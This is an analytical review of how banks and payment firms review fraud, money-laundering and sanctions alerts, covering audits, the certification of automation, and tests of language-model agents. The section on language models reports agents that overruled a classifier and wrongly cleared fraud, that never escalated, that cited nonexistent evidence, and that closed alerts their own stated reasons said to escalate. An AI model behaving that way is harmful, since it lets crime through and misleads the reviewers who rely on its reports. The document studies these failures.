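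Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, doubt that active learning suits fraud review. They argue that a person has to verify each fraud anyway, so the aim should be to send reviewers as few legitimate transactions as possible, whether or not the classifier improves. This makes sense if fraud stays the same, but a firm that reviews only what its model already suspects may not notice when fraud changes.

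Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show how reviewing only the riskiest cases can lead a model to learn something false. In their simulation, each insurance claim has two characteristics, with values between 0 and 1, that are equally important signs of fraud. Both have a true weight of 1, but the insurer starts out believing the weights are 2 and 1. It investigates 1,000 claims one by one and updates its belief each time.

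If the insurer always investigates the most suspicious claim, it always picks one in which both characteristics equal 1. From such claims it can learn that the two weights sum to 2, but not how to divide that sum between them. It therefore settles on weights of about 1.5 and 0.5 and wrongly concludes that one characteristic matters three times as much as the other. Investigating more claims of the same kind doesn't correct this error.

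Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims for review at random, with a probability proportional to how likely each is to be fraudulent. Suspicious claims are still reviewed most often, but less suspicious ones are sometimes reviewed too. In the simulation, the insurer using this method learned the correct weights.

Real firms are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because their most suspicious cases aren't identical. The simulation also made it easy to find fraud through exploration, since every claim had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent. When fraud is rare, a reviewer who looks beyond the riskiest cases will mostly find honest customers.

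### Random audits and tests below the threshold

If a bank audits a random 1% of its unflagged transactions and finds three crimes, it can estimate that it missed about 300. Below-threshold testing covers only a narrow band of transactions, but missed crimes should be more common there. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, says a firm that skips such tests can never prove what it misses. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) says US examiners test transactions on both sides of the threshold, and HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists threshold tuning and periodic review among the key processes.

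The table shows what 10,000 extra reviews would find in the million-transaction example. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 1,667 hours, about half the time the bank spends on all its alerts.

| Where the bank samples | Transactions | Illicit | Expected in 10,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reviewers closed | 19,181 | 200 | 104 |
| Just below the threshold | 30,070 | 100 | 33 |
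| All unflagged transactions | 979,220 | 200 | 2 |

Two crimes are too few for a good estimate. If the bank found two, the number it had missed could plausibly be from about 24 to 700. The sample would also have a 13% chance of containing none, and a manager might then conclude that the software misses nothing.

Reviewers' mistakes would make the audit even less informative. If they wrongly escalated 1% of the legitimate transactions, the audit would produce about 100 false positives alongside one or two real crimes. Unless the bank investigated all of these more thoroughly, it would conclude that it was missing about 10,000 crimes instead of 200.

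Below-threshold testing is about 16 times as productive in this example, but it can't find the other 100 illicit transactions, which have lower scores. The bank could split its reviews between the two samples, as long as it records each transaction's chance of selection and makes a separate estimate for each group.

Sampling transactions near a threshold is more useful when criminals have learned where it is. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) presents a statistical test for whether launderers are keeping payments just below a bank's confidential thresholds. Simulations suggest the test works when as few as 0.1–0.5% of transactions belong to such a scheme. A bank could run it before deciding where to focus its reviews.

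A payment firm needs a different kind of audit for the payments it refuses. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk by Manapat, describes how adding randomness to live decisions at the payment company Stripe gives correct evaluations and unbiased training data. For example, if a firm approves a random 5% of the payments its model would refuse, each approved payment represents 20 that the model would refuse. This lets some fraud through, and approving a fraudulent order for the $600 phone costs the shop $600, compared with $5 for a review.

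### When audits justify automation

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) asks how much audit evidence a firm needs before it lets software approve or refuse payments without human review. The firm sets a maximum error rate, such as 2% fraud among automatic approvals, and the software may act alone only where recent audits indicate that its error rate is within that limit.

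Deng first proves that past labels can't establish the current risk without an assumption about change over time. Suppose that a firm has audited thousands of old payments and wants to approve a group of today's payments, whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. Its data are equally consistent with none of today's payments being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent. The firm has the same evidence in either case, so it makes the same decision, and if all the payments are fraudulent, every approval is wrong. Therefore no procedure can guarantee a limit below 100% on the share of today's payments that are fraudulent.

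The proof means that the firm has to decide how fast risk could rise. Deng points out that the firm can't work this out by watching the scores, because fraud can increase while the scores stay the same. Automation can still be reasonable, since nobody expects all payments to become fraudulent overnight.

The certification procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a fixed share of payments at random for audit, including payments that the software would otherwise decide alone.
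2. Use only the audits whose outcomes have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audited payments on the automatic side of it and the mistakes among them.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the error rate that allows for bad luck in the sample, and add an allowance for change since the audits.
5. Choose the threshold that automates the most payments while keeping this total within the firm's limit. People review the rest.

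A threshold for automatic approval passes if:

*U* + *L* × *age* ≤ α

Here *U* is the upper limit from step 4, *L* is the fastest daily rise in the error rate that the firm considers possible, *age* is the average age of the audits in days, and α is the firm's limit.

Strict limits require many audits. For a single test at 95% confidence with no allowance for change, the firm would need at least 149 mistake-free audits to certify a 2% limit and 2,995 to certify a 0.1% limit. If the allowance for change takes up half of the 2% limit, the minimum rises to 299. Deng's procedure requires more, because it tests many thresholds in every period and some would otherwise pass by luck.

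In one example, the firm had 6,643 audits with 85 mistakes, an error rate of 1.28%. The upper bound on that rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the threshold passed. The software then approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and people reviewed the other 490 plus 308 audits. The actual fraud rate among the approvals was 1.48%. However, the upper bound assumed that the error rate had not changed since the audits, which were 15 days old on average. If the firm had allowed for a rise of only 0.01 percentage points a day, the bound would have been 2.06% and the threshold would have failed.

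### Results on three datasets

Deng tested the procedure on online purchases (IEEE-CIS), card payments (ULB-Worldline) and bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++). The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published rates.

| | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
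| Decided automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Total review workload | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Share of all fraud approved automatically | 32% | 6% | Up to 25% |

Fraud among the automatic approvals stayed within the limits on average. But a small share can still add up to a lot of crime, as with the limit on launderers among cleared accounts. Only about 3.7% of the online purchases were fraudulent, so nearly a third of all the fraud got through. The limit also gives small and large frauds equal weight. In the card data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved.

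The workload figures are low only compared with reviewing everything. The million-transaction bank reviews 20,780 transactions, or about 2%, and a workload of 24% would raise that to 240,000. Audits account for much of the workload, and made up more than half of it in the bitcoin test. They can also save work if there aren't too many. With online purchases, auditing 5% gave a workload of 27.0%, because the evidence supported less automation. Auditing 10% lowered the workload to 23.2%, and auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

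These results all assume that risk doesn't change. The next table shows the share of decisions automated when the firm allows for some change in risk, measured as a percentage of the firm's limit. A period is a day for online purchases, an hour for card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for bitcoin.

| Possible rise in risk per period | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
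|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% of the limit | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% of the limit | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% of the limit | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |

For online purchases, 2.5% of the limit is 0.05 percentage points a day. Allowing for even this modest change almost eliminates automation, so the choice of allowance matters more than any other part of the procedure. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from earlier data, but the audits were too sparse. An allowance that is too low can lead the procedure to approve unsafe automation. In a separate stress test where the true risk was slightly above the limit, this happened up to 61% of the time with an allowance half the correct size, compared with 4% with the correct allowance.

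Deng also tested a simpler policy that set thresholds once, from earlier audits, and never changed them. It did about as well on these datasets, automating 82–89% of decisions and keeping average fraud within the same limits. It needed slightly more review work for online purchases but less for the other two datasets. Updating the evidence might be worthwhile when fraud changes suddenly, but these tests don't show that.

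Another test, on synthetic account applications, failed a check that Deng had set in advance. The procedure should have stopped automating when the allowance reached 10% of the limit per month, but it still automated 99.2% of decisions. Only 1.3% of those applications were fraudulent, so a firm could have approved them all and stayed within the 2% limit.

Deng simulated the audits and the delays, since the public datasets contain neither. In the main results, audit outcomes arrived after three periods, or three hours for card payments. An investigator who reaches the cardholder quickly could confirm fraud in that time, but Nguyen and colleagues found that 70% of compromised cards had still not been blocked after a day. With 10% of card payments audited, increasing the delay from zero to seven hours cut the share of periods in which any automation was possible from 25% to 3%.

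The simulated audits were also always correct. If auditors missed half of the frauds, as the retailer's analysts did in the experiments, the true error rate in Deng's example would be about 2.6% rather than 1.28%, and the procedure would approve automation that exceeded the firm's limit. The problem would be worst in money laundering, where an audit usually produces only another reviewer's opinion.

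## Tests of language models as alert reviewers

Some firms now use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to handle alerts first. The model can gather evidence, recommend a verdict to the reviewer, or close some alerts without human review.

A language model that closes alerts before human review adds a third stage, so the serial rule applies again. In the million-transaction example, the reviewers receive 800 illicit alerts and 19,980 legitimate ones. Suppose a model first closes 5% of the illicit alerts and 70% of the legitimate ones. The reviewers then have 6,754 alerts to read instead of 20,780, which takes 1,126 hours instead of 3,463. If they stay as accurate as before, the system catches 570 illicit transactions instead of 600 and wrongly escalates 300 legitimate ones instead of 999.

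If the model only recommends a verdict, the result depends on how reviewers use the recommendation. If they approved every one, they would escalate 760 illicit transactions and 5,994 legitimate ones, the same as the model would alone. Reviewers now have to check a machine's reasoning, and people often rely too much on a machine that is usually right. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the machine's output.

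### An agent that overruled a classifier

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether a language model could improve on a fraud classifier by investigating payments the classifier was unsure about. The test used 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate payments that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. The payments came from PaySim, a simulated record of mobile money transfers.

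The model worked as an agent, calling software tools to collect evidence before it decided. Four tools gave it the details of the payment, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the links between the accounts involved, and the distance to the most similar known frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain why.

The agent was right about 39 of the 60 payments (65.0%). Treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud, without the agent, gave 43 correct answers (71.7%). The agent's answer differed from the classifier's for eight payments and was wrong for six of them. In all six errors, the score was in the fraud range, but the agent cleared the payment because it was closer to a known legitimate one. One of the agent's explanations described the score as "the strongest piece of evidence", but the agent still cleared the payment.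 Its explanations were often coherent even when it was wrong, so a reviewer couldn't have relied on incoherent writing to spot the mistakes.

A gap of four payments could easily be chance, since a split at least as uneven as six to two happens about 29% of the time between equally good methods. The result also depends on half the sample being fraud. The agent missed six more of the 30 frauds than the classifier did, but wrongly flagged two fewer of the 30 legitimate payments. Sharma found that only about 0.18% of payments in a similar score range were fraudulent. Among 100,000 such payments, the same rates would mean 36 more missed frauds and about 6,650 fewer false positives, so the agent would be more accurate than the classifier while still missing more fraud. A difference of two payments is very weak evidence for the false-positive figure, but accuracy on a half-fraud sample clearly can't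 settle which method a firm should prefer.

Sharma then tried a rule that escalates a payment to a person if the agent disagrees with a score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule escalated two payments, both of which the agent had got wrong, and the agent's accuracy on the other 58 was 67.2%. The classifier alone still did better on those 58, with 41 correct (70.7%). The agent could have escalated payments itself but never did.

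The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. It is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result is poor evidence about what they could do. A stronger model might weigh the evidence better, but it wouldn't have much more of it, because most senders in PaySim make only one payment and so have no customer history to investigate.

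### An agent that writes its own analysis

*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents have more freedom and more data. The system, first published as FAA, investigates card payments using several agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One agent plans the next step, another writes and runs code to analyse past transactions, and a third interprets the resulting charts. If a purchase was made 500 miles from the cardholder's home, for example, the planner might request a map of the past week's purchases. When the planner has enough evidence, one agent writes a report and another gives a verdict based on it.

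On balanced samples of 500 payments from two synthetic datasets, the full system caught 98–99% of frauds and wrongly flagged 1–2% of legitimate payments. But only about 0.5% of all payments in one of the datasets are fraudulent, and at that rate the same error rates would mean that only about 18% of flagged payments were fraudulent.

A second test was closer to how a firm might use the system. Shuster and colleagues ran an ordinary fraud detector on about 500,000 transactions and let the agents decide the 1,500 closest to its threshold. Overall sensitivity rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other. False positives also fell, to about four per 100,000 legitimate transactions.

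These agents improved on their detector, while Sharma's agent did worse than its classifier. The agents that improved used a newer model and could search whole card histories, either of which could explain the difference. Simulated fraud can also be too easy to find. Sharma found that the sender's balances in PaySim revealed most of its frauds. A classifier's average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, was 0.998 with the balances and 0.77 without them. Shuster and colleagues removed the word "fraud" from merchants' names in one dataset, but less obvious clues may remain.

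The researchers had no fraud expert to judge the evidence, so they used two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models rated all of the evidence as relevant and roughly 70% of it as having a strong effect on suspicion. The study didn't test whether an analyst would decide better or faster with these reports.

### Retrieved evidence and invented citations

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* compares several methods of money-laundering triage, mainly on simulated alerts based on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. A language model did worse than ordinary classifiers until it had more evidence.

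| Method | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 78% | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 66% | 42% |
| Network model | 71% | 46% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence and checks | 75% | 53% |

Without retrieval, the language model saw only a summary of the alert and its transactions. With retrieval, it also received relevant policies, customer details and similar past cases. Those cases came from the classifiers' training data, so part of the improvement may come from giving the language model information the classifiers already had.

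The checks change a fact or remove a piece of evidence, then test whether the recommendation and its explanation change as they should. They matter for a reviewer who has to rely on the write-up. Without retrieval, 38% of the model's citations referred to evidence that didn't exist. With retrieval and checks, this fell to 2%, and the rate of wrong numbers and dates fell from 11% to 3%.

When the researchers removed an important piece of cited evidence, even the best version responded properly only 76% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reviewer could confirm that every citation was genuine and still not know what the recommendation depended on.

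### Matching names against sanctions lists

Banks also compare the names of customers and payees with lists of people and organisations under government sanctions. Software flags similar names, and reviewers close the many alerts that concern somebody else. These alerts are better suited to testing than money-laundering alerts, because researchers can build cases in which they know whether a flagged name belongs to someone on the list.

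*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve staff, compared language models from four companies with fuzzy matching, the usual method, which scores how similar two spellings are. The study took 689 organisation names and addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, the same entry written differently, and a similar entry that should not match. For instance, "Mellat Ins. Co." should match "Mellat Insurance Company", but "Mellot Insurance Corp." should not.

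On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives, with the same gain in detection. The language models therefore reduced both false positives and false negatives, which moving a threshold can't do. The 11% is a relative increase, so if fuzzy matching found 80 of 100 true matches, the language models would find about 89.

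The test left out people's names, as well as Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common original languages on the US lists. GPT-4o helped write the similar names, so the correct answers depend partly on what one language model generated as a match. Allen and Hatfield checked its output and didn't test GPT-4o itself.

The larger models took almost half a second per comparison. At that speed, checking one customer against 7,000 list entries one by one would take nearly an hour. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade in which fuzzy matching settles the clear cases and a language model decides those with a similarity score between 45 and 98 out of 100. The cascade cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, although they chose the two limits by looking at screening results. They didn't measure how much time reviewers would save.

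### Closing sanctions alerts under a written policy

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested language models more directly on the reviewer's job. Huyut, who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, created 12,200 artificial customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. Some of those 1,200 had Turkish spellings of their names, typing errors or small mistakes in their dates of birth.

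Huyut gave three language models each alert with a bank policy that let them close it only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly a different one. All three were current open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, but not the strongest models available. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted.

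| Reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0% | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 206 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 7 |

The models cut the number of innocent customers escalated by 31–98%, but they also cleared some sanctioned people. The first column excludes 21 sanctioned customers whom Huyut had accidentally given conflicting dates of birth. Excluding them reversed the study's conclusion about safety.

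Before the experiment, Huyut registered a safety standard that required the results to rule out a miss rate more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models met it at first. But the analysis counted most of the rule's decisions to clear the 21 customers as misses, although clearing them was correct under the policy. The models looked safe partly because they escalated customers they should have cleared. Once Huyut removed the 21 customers from the analysis, the rule missed nobody and no model met the standard.

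The three models made different errors. DeepSeek's model mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts. Another treated names as different because of a changed word order or a typing error. The third closed alerts that, by its own written reasons, should have been escalated.

Fuzzy matching caused most of the misses. It raised no alert on 83 of the 1,200 listed people, largely because it found only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, so the language models never reviewed those people. The models then missed another 17 to 25. Huyut recommends using the models only after a fixed date check, and escalating every alert where the name is in doubt. That would give up some of the savings, since the models beat the date rule by judging names.

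### Results from banks and regulators

The largest reported time savings are in writing up cases. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes trials that Hong Kong's banking regulator ran with ten banks. The banks spent 30–80% less time preparing suspicious transaction reports and case narratives, and users rated 86% of the models' outputs favourably. Neither figure measures whether the banks reported the right customers. Since most alerts never lead to a report, even an 80% saving on reports could leave much of the review time unchanged.

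One bank in the trials split the writing of fraud investigation reports into two tasks and used a language model mainly to extract facts from the source documents. The bank expected this to give more consistent results than asking the model to do everything. A reviewer can also check an extracted date or amount against the original more easily than they can check a judgement about whether someone is suspicious.

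At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues likewise gave a narrow task to the language model that explains their money-mule alerts. They instructed it to cite only the ten inputs, out of about 280, that most affected the classifier's score. This reduces the risk of invented evidence, but the analyst then mostly reads a plain-English account of what drove the score, and is more likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

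*Co-Investigator AI* adds another machine check, in which one agent reviews another's draft report for coherence and compliance with the rules. This check could catch a missing detail, but it could still pass a coherent report that wrongly accuses a customer.

Regulators still expect people to be responsible for the outcome. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) places that responsibility on senior management and boards, and says banks must be able to explain how they manage over-reliance on AI. *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) reports that few banks there use autonomous agents in core detection, and that the regulator expects AI to work as a supervised "co-pilot" for now. According to Huyut, EU rules that apply from July 2027 will require "meaningful human intervention" when an AI system helps decide whether to accept,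 refuse or keep a customer. It would be hard to describe approving every draft as meaningful intervention.

### The missing comparison with people

None of these results compares a language model's decisions with those of human reviewers on the same cases.

| Study | Final decisions | Time saved | Quality of the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Measured | Not measured | Read for patterns, not scored |
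| Shuster and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Scored by other language models |
| *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* | Measured | Not measured | Citations and numbers checked |
| Allen and Hatfield | Name and address matches only | Computing time only | Not measured |
| Huyut | Measured | Number of escalations only | Stated reasons checked against the facts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of alerts confirmed, whole system | Not measured | Analysts' comments |
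| HKMA, headline figures | Not measured | 30–80% on reports | Users' ratings |

The number of cases needed for a fair comparison would depend on how often people make mistakes. If the retailer's analysts miss half of the frauds they review and a language model misses 30%, a test in which each reviews about 90 frauds would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If sanctions reviewers miss 4% of listed people and a model misses 2%, each would need to review about 1,140 listed people for the same chance. The firm would also need a group of reviewers who see the model's draft, because it can't learn how often people would correct the model's mistakes by testing people and models separately.

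## Case studies and surveys of banks

Banks have used triage models on live alerts since at least 2020. Published accounts mostly cover how much work the models saved, how many more reports the banks filed and what staff thought of the models. They rarely include how many alerts on illicit activity a model closed, which a bank needs to know before it stops reviewing low-scoring alerts.

### One model, two designs

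In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) studied a European bank that tried two ways of using the same triage model. They held 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021 with staff who developed, validated or worked alongside the model. Gerlings also followed the project through its daily meetings, emails and chat messages.

The bank runs its transactions through 70 to 100 rules. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave each alert from some of the simpler rules a score of 1 to 100.

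Under automatic closure, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts and a dedicated team checked them. Other reviewers never saw these alerts. Under prioritisation, planners assigned the riskiest alerts first, and the model closed none. Reviewers could see each alert's score and risk level (low, medium or high).

Automatic closure cut reviewers' workload by about 20%, but Gerlings and Constantiou don't report how long the dedicated team spent checking the closed alerts. If the team reviewed each one as thoroughly as a normal alert, the bank saved no time overall during the test. One reviewer worried about having to reinvestigate alerts that the model had closed, but liked that the model absorbed the rush of alerts in the first 10 to 12 days of the month, because the bank would otherwise need extra staff who would have nothing to do after the rush.

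The two designs made different people responsible for mistakes. Under automatic closure, the developers and data scientists were responsible for the model's decisions. One data scientist said it "doesn't really matter whether investigators understand it or not". Planners were responsible for all the alerts from a country, but they received only counts of the model's closures and no information about its accuracy. Prioritisation made reviewers responsible again, although nobody had properly explained the scores to them, and one planner asked what a low score meant.

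Automatic closure also left less documentation. Reviewers wrote a comment explaining why they closed an alert, but the model recorded only a score. That is a problem if an auditor or regulator later asks about the alert, or if an investigator needs to include it in a larger case. The developers had plenty of performance statistics, but these don't explain individual decisions, and one data scientist doubted that anybody could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and not others.

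The Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, accepts that models can't write explanations like a reviewer's. It recommends listing the inputs that most affected the score and relying more on evidence that the model works well overall. That evidence then has to include a credible estimate of false negatives.

### How a priority label affects reviewers

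One reviewer at the European bank had never looked closely at the scores, but said the low, medium or high label "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought a score might help some reviewers decide but might also bias them. Gerlings and Constantiou warn that reviewers may put little effort into low-scoring alerts and more into high-scoring ones.

The interviews show that at least one reviewer noticed an influence from the risk labels, but not how large it was. They also don't show whether it did harm, since spending more time on high-risk alerts is sensible if the labels are accurate. Experiments with professional fraud analysts have also produced conflicting results on whether a visible score makes decisions better or worse.

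A low-priority label could also make the model look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 low-priority alerts include 20 illicit ones. Reviewers who caught 75% would report 15. If the label led them to read less carefully and catch only half, they would report 10, and the share of low-priority alerts that ended in a report would fall from 1.5% to 1%. The bank might take this as evidence that it could safely close such alerts automatically.

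Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from reviewers or explaining it in terms reviewers use. Planners wanted to keep the scores, and a bank could show them only to planners. Reviewers who knew the riskiest alerts came first could still guess an alert's priority from its place in the queue, so the bank might also need to mix in some low-scoring alerts at random.

The study gives no error rates for either design, though the dedicated team's checks could have shown what share of automatically closed alerts should have stayed open.

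### Setting alerts aside at a bank in the UAE

Halford, Gibson and colleagues (2025) report a more recent live test in *Developing a scoring model for managing money laundering transactions using machine learning*. The test took place in the compliance team of a bank in the United Arab Emirates, according to a companion report, ADGM Academy's *A Risk Scoring Model for Managing Money Laundering Transactions* (2025).

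The researchers trained a model on past alerts to mimic reviewers' decisions and added it to the bank's existing rules. The model "hibernated" low-risk alerts, setting them aside without review. Medium-risk alerts went to first-level reviewers, and high-risk alerts went straight to a second-level team for detailed investigation.

Before the change, staff had to review every alert. By the end of the test, the model was hibernating 19% of alerts and sending 18% straight to the second level, which left 63% for first-level review. The time to investigate and file a report fell by 61%.

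Faster reporting doesn't necessarily mean less work. Suppose a first-level review takes 10 minutes and a second-level investigation takes an hour. For every 1,000 alerts, the bank would skip 370 first-level reviews and save about 62 hours. But first-level reviewers would have closed some of the 180 alerts that the model escalated, and each of those now takes an hour to investigate. If there are more than about 62 of them, the total workload would rise.

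Halford and colleagues report that the model consistently identified low-risk alerts correctly. Since the model learned from past reviews, this may mean only that reviewers would have closed the same alerts. The abstract doesn't include a false negative rate or state whether anyone later checked or reopened the hibernated alerts.

*Large Retail Bank Uses AI to Reduce False Positives by 33%*, a brochure from the monitoring software vendor NICE Actimize, describes a system that escalates a hibernated alert if the risk later increases. This would help catch a customer whose behaviour gets more suspicious, but not one who moves criminal money once and then stops.

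The software in the brochure hibernated 15,325 (33%) of an unnamed bank's 46,033 alerts. The title calls this a 33% reduction in false positives, which counts every hibernated alert as a false positive.

### Estimating false negatives in live use

In live use, a bank can measure precision from its reviewers' verdicts, but it has to estimate sensitivity. The Dutch Banking Association suggests sampling below the cut-off, and also calculating the share of true cases at each score above the cut-off and extending the trend to lower scores.

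When Dutch banks let models close obvious false positives, staff check a random sample of the closed alerts. According to the white paper, these samples tend to be small because reviewers have little time. Suppose a model closes 20,000 of a bank's 100,000 alerts, and reviewers find 2,900 true cases among the rest. They then check 500 of the closed alerts and find two more. The best estimate is that the model closed 80 true cases, but the number could plausibly be between 10 and 290. The model's sensitivity could therefore be between 91% and 99.7%.

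Reviewers also often check sampled alerts less thoroughly, for instance without contacting the customer. If these lighter checks caught only half of the true cases, the best estimate would double to 160.

Banks that replace their rules with a model sometimes face a demand that the model find everything the rules found. The Dutch Banking Association calls this "no SAR left behind" standard unrealistic and argues that a net improvement should be enough. For instance, if the rules led to 100 reports and the model leads to 130, the bank could accept the model despite its missing 15 of the original 100.

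That seems reasonable if the 15 missed cases are a random mixture, but much less so if they are all the reports about human trafficking. The white paper therefore recommends checking whether any one type of crime makes up too many of the missed cases. The number of reports is also a weak test of improvement if the bank over-reports.

### HSBC's results

HSBC has published some of the most detailed results of any named bank. It developed a model with Google and first piloted it in 2021. Celent's *HSBC* (2023) describes the model as the bank's primary monitoring system, so it replaced the first stage instead of sorting alerts that rules had already produced.

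In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* (May, 2023), an HSBC executive writing on Google's website compared the 12 months before and after the AI system's launch. Alerts fell by 60%, and the bank identified twice as much financial crime in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking.

HSBC's own web page, *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, refers to 60% fewer "false positive cases", which is not the same as 60% fewer alerts. Neither page gives the underlying counts. The table shows what each version would mean if 5% of the old alerts had been true cases.

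| | Alerts | True cases | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 60% fewer alerts, twice the true cases | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 60% fewer alerts, four times the true cases | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 60% fewer false positives, twice the true cases | 48 | 10 | 38 | 21% |
| 60% fewer false positives, four times the true cases | 58 | 20 | 38 | 34% |

Precision would improve a lot under every version of these figures, but the "financial crime" in them probably means suspicious activity reports. According to *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O’Donogue, 2025), HSBC's head of financial crime risk models said the bank had found more than twice as many reports as under the old rules, and had found them four times faster.

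HSBC's results contain some information about false negatives. If there was about as much reportable activity in both years and the bank applied the same standard, the old system caught at most half of it in commercial banking and about a quarter in retail banking. This is better evidence about missed cases than most banks have published, but it concerns the system HSBC replaced, and the new one could still be missing most laundering.

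Part of the increase may also come from the reviewers. May writes that fewer alerts gave reviewers more time for suspicious cases, so they may have caught some that they would previously have closed. The comparison leaves out the first month after the launch so that a backlog of old suspicious activity wouldn't inflate the results. If clearing the backlog took longer than a month, the increase is still overstated.

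HSBC could have learned more about the new system by running it alongside the old one on the same customers. Suppose the old rules found 100 true cases and the new system found 200, including 80 of those 100. If the two systems missed cases independently, the new system would have caught about 80% of all true cases, which implies a total of about 250. Both systems would probably miss some of the same well-hidden schemes, so the real share would be lower. Reviewers would also have to work through both sets of alerts, and the Dutch Banking Association doesn't think banks should have to do this by default.

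Other banks' accounts are harder to compare. Capital One's *How Machine Learning can help fight money laundering* describes a random forest that the US bank began using in August 2020, partly to prioritise investigations by risk. OCBC in Singapore published precision and sensitivity for its money-mule model, but only for reviewed cases.

### What surveys add

Surveys cover more banks than case studies do, but they mostly collect opinions. The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study is more useful because it counted alerts, reports and high-risk customers. The 19 banks in the study rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a report.

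The banks also compared payments and accounts with US sanctions lists. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks found no true customer matches. That result could mean either that a bank had no sanctioned customers or that it missed them all.

These counts are from 2017 and predate most of the triage models described above. In a survey from late that year, EY found that the share of alerts leading to a report hadn't improved since 2014.

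1LoD's *The 2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2025) covered just over 25 organisations. Many of its percentages are consistent with 18 answers, and if that was the number, a single bank could change a result by almost six percentage points. 1LoD runs conferences and surveys on compliance in banking, and the survey's co-sponsor, WorkFusion, sells software that automates this work.

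Of the respondents, 94% named heavy manual workloads as a challenge, yet 88% said they had enough staff. About 22% rated their anti-money-laundering and customer checks "very effective" at identifying financial crime risks, and the other 78% rated them "somewhat effective". Only 41% said they measured their teams by the quality of investigations.

The head of financial crime at a UK bank told 1LoD that the bank already ranked alerts by risk and was close to not processing the lowest-ranked ones. 1LoD gives the example of a bank that closes alerts with a 95% chance of being false or not worth investigating. If only 5% of a bank's alerts lead to a report, the average alert meets that cut-off, so the bank could close most of its alerts and miss a large share of its true cases.

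1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) covers how banks monitor their own staff's trading, messages and calls for market abuse, rather than how they monitor customers' payments. MCO, a compliance software company, co-sponsored it. The review process is similar, though, and first-level alert review accounts for most of the cost and effort. According to 1LoD, some banks, mostly mid-sized ones, are adopting services that replace first-level analysts with AI agents.

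In the same survey, 93% of banks were confident that their surveillance could detect future market abuse. Confidence is poor evidence about false negatives, because a bank usually doesn't notice the cases it misses.

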